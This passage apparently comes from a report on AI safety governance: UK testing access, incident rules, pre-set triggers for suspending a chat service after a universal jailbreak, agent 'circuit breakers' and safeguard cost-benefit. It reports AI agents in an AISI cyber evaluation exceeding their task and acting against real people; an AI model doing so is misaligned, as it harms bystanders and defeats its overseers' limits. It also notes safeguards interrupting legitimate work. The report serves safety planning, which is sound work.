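Public bodies have expertise but limited power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models. Voluntary access can also become uncertain. In September 2026, reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. In October, Britain's AI minister said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

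The AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it doesn't seek to mandate requirements for developers. But the British government plans new rules on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. These rules could give outsiders better evidence of failures after release, but they wouldn't replace a review before release.

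### When to suspend the service

A developer should decide before release what would make it suspend the service, because afterwards every hour offline costs money and annoys customers. For the chat service, the rules might be:

- If a universal jailbreak works on the current version, stop giving detailed biology answers to unverified customers the same day.
- If the red team's results show that safeguards now cost an attacker less than about six weeks, which is where the example reaches its threshold, restrict access until they improve.
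- If the classifiers or the flag counter stop working, block biology answers until they run again.
- If the developer adds a tool or changes the model, keep the new version from customers until the red team has tested it.

Each rule needs a named person with the authority to apply it, and conditions for resuming service. Somebody should confirm a reported jailbreak before applying a rule, or anyone could shut down the service with a false report. Most of these rules suspend only part of the service, which makes them easier to apply promptly.

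During one of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber evaluations, AI agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. By October 1, it had made these changes and could resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

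Agents may do damage before a person can react, so Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend "circuit breakers", here meaning software that automatically suspends an agent when it crosses a limit. The software revokes the agent's credentials, blocks its outgoing connections, disables its tools and restricts its access to data, all at once. For the mail assistant, a single message to an address the owner hasn't approved should trigger the circuit breaker, because the tool limits were supposed to prevent any such message.

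### What a safeguard is worth

Suppose the chat service's identity checks cost $5 for each of 200,000 customers, or $1 million a year. Together with the account closures, they reduce extra successes from 0.08 to 0.01 a year. If one success would cause $1 billion of harm, the reduction is worth $70 million a year, so the checks seem clearly worth the money.

That result assumes ten attempts a year, and nobody can count those attempts reliably. At one attempt every ten years, the checks would be worth only $700,000, less than they cost. They break even at about one attempt every seven years. A developer should publish this range instead of a single estimate, so critics can see which guess would change the decision.

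The $5 also leaves out the parent who doesn't want to show identification before asking about a child's illness, and the student who leaves for a service with weaker safeguards. These losses should be listed beside the calculation, because putting a price on them would mostly hide the disagreement about how much they matter. The developer could reduce them by asking for identification only after an account has several flags. Most customers would then never have to show it, but an attacker could make a few attempts from each new account before being asked.

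Safeguards can also make a model less useful for tasks the developer didn't expect them to affect. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, especially long tasks. OpenAI's monitoring of tool use also requires a lot of computation. A developer should measure these effects after release and remove safeguards that add too little protection, like the six weak layers that Alotaibi and colleagues added to a guard model.
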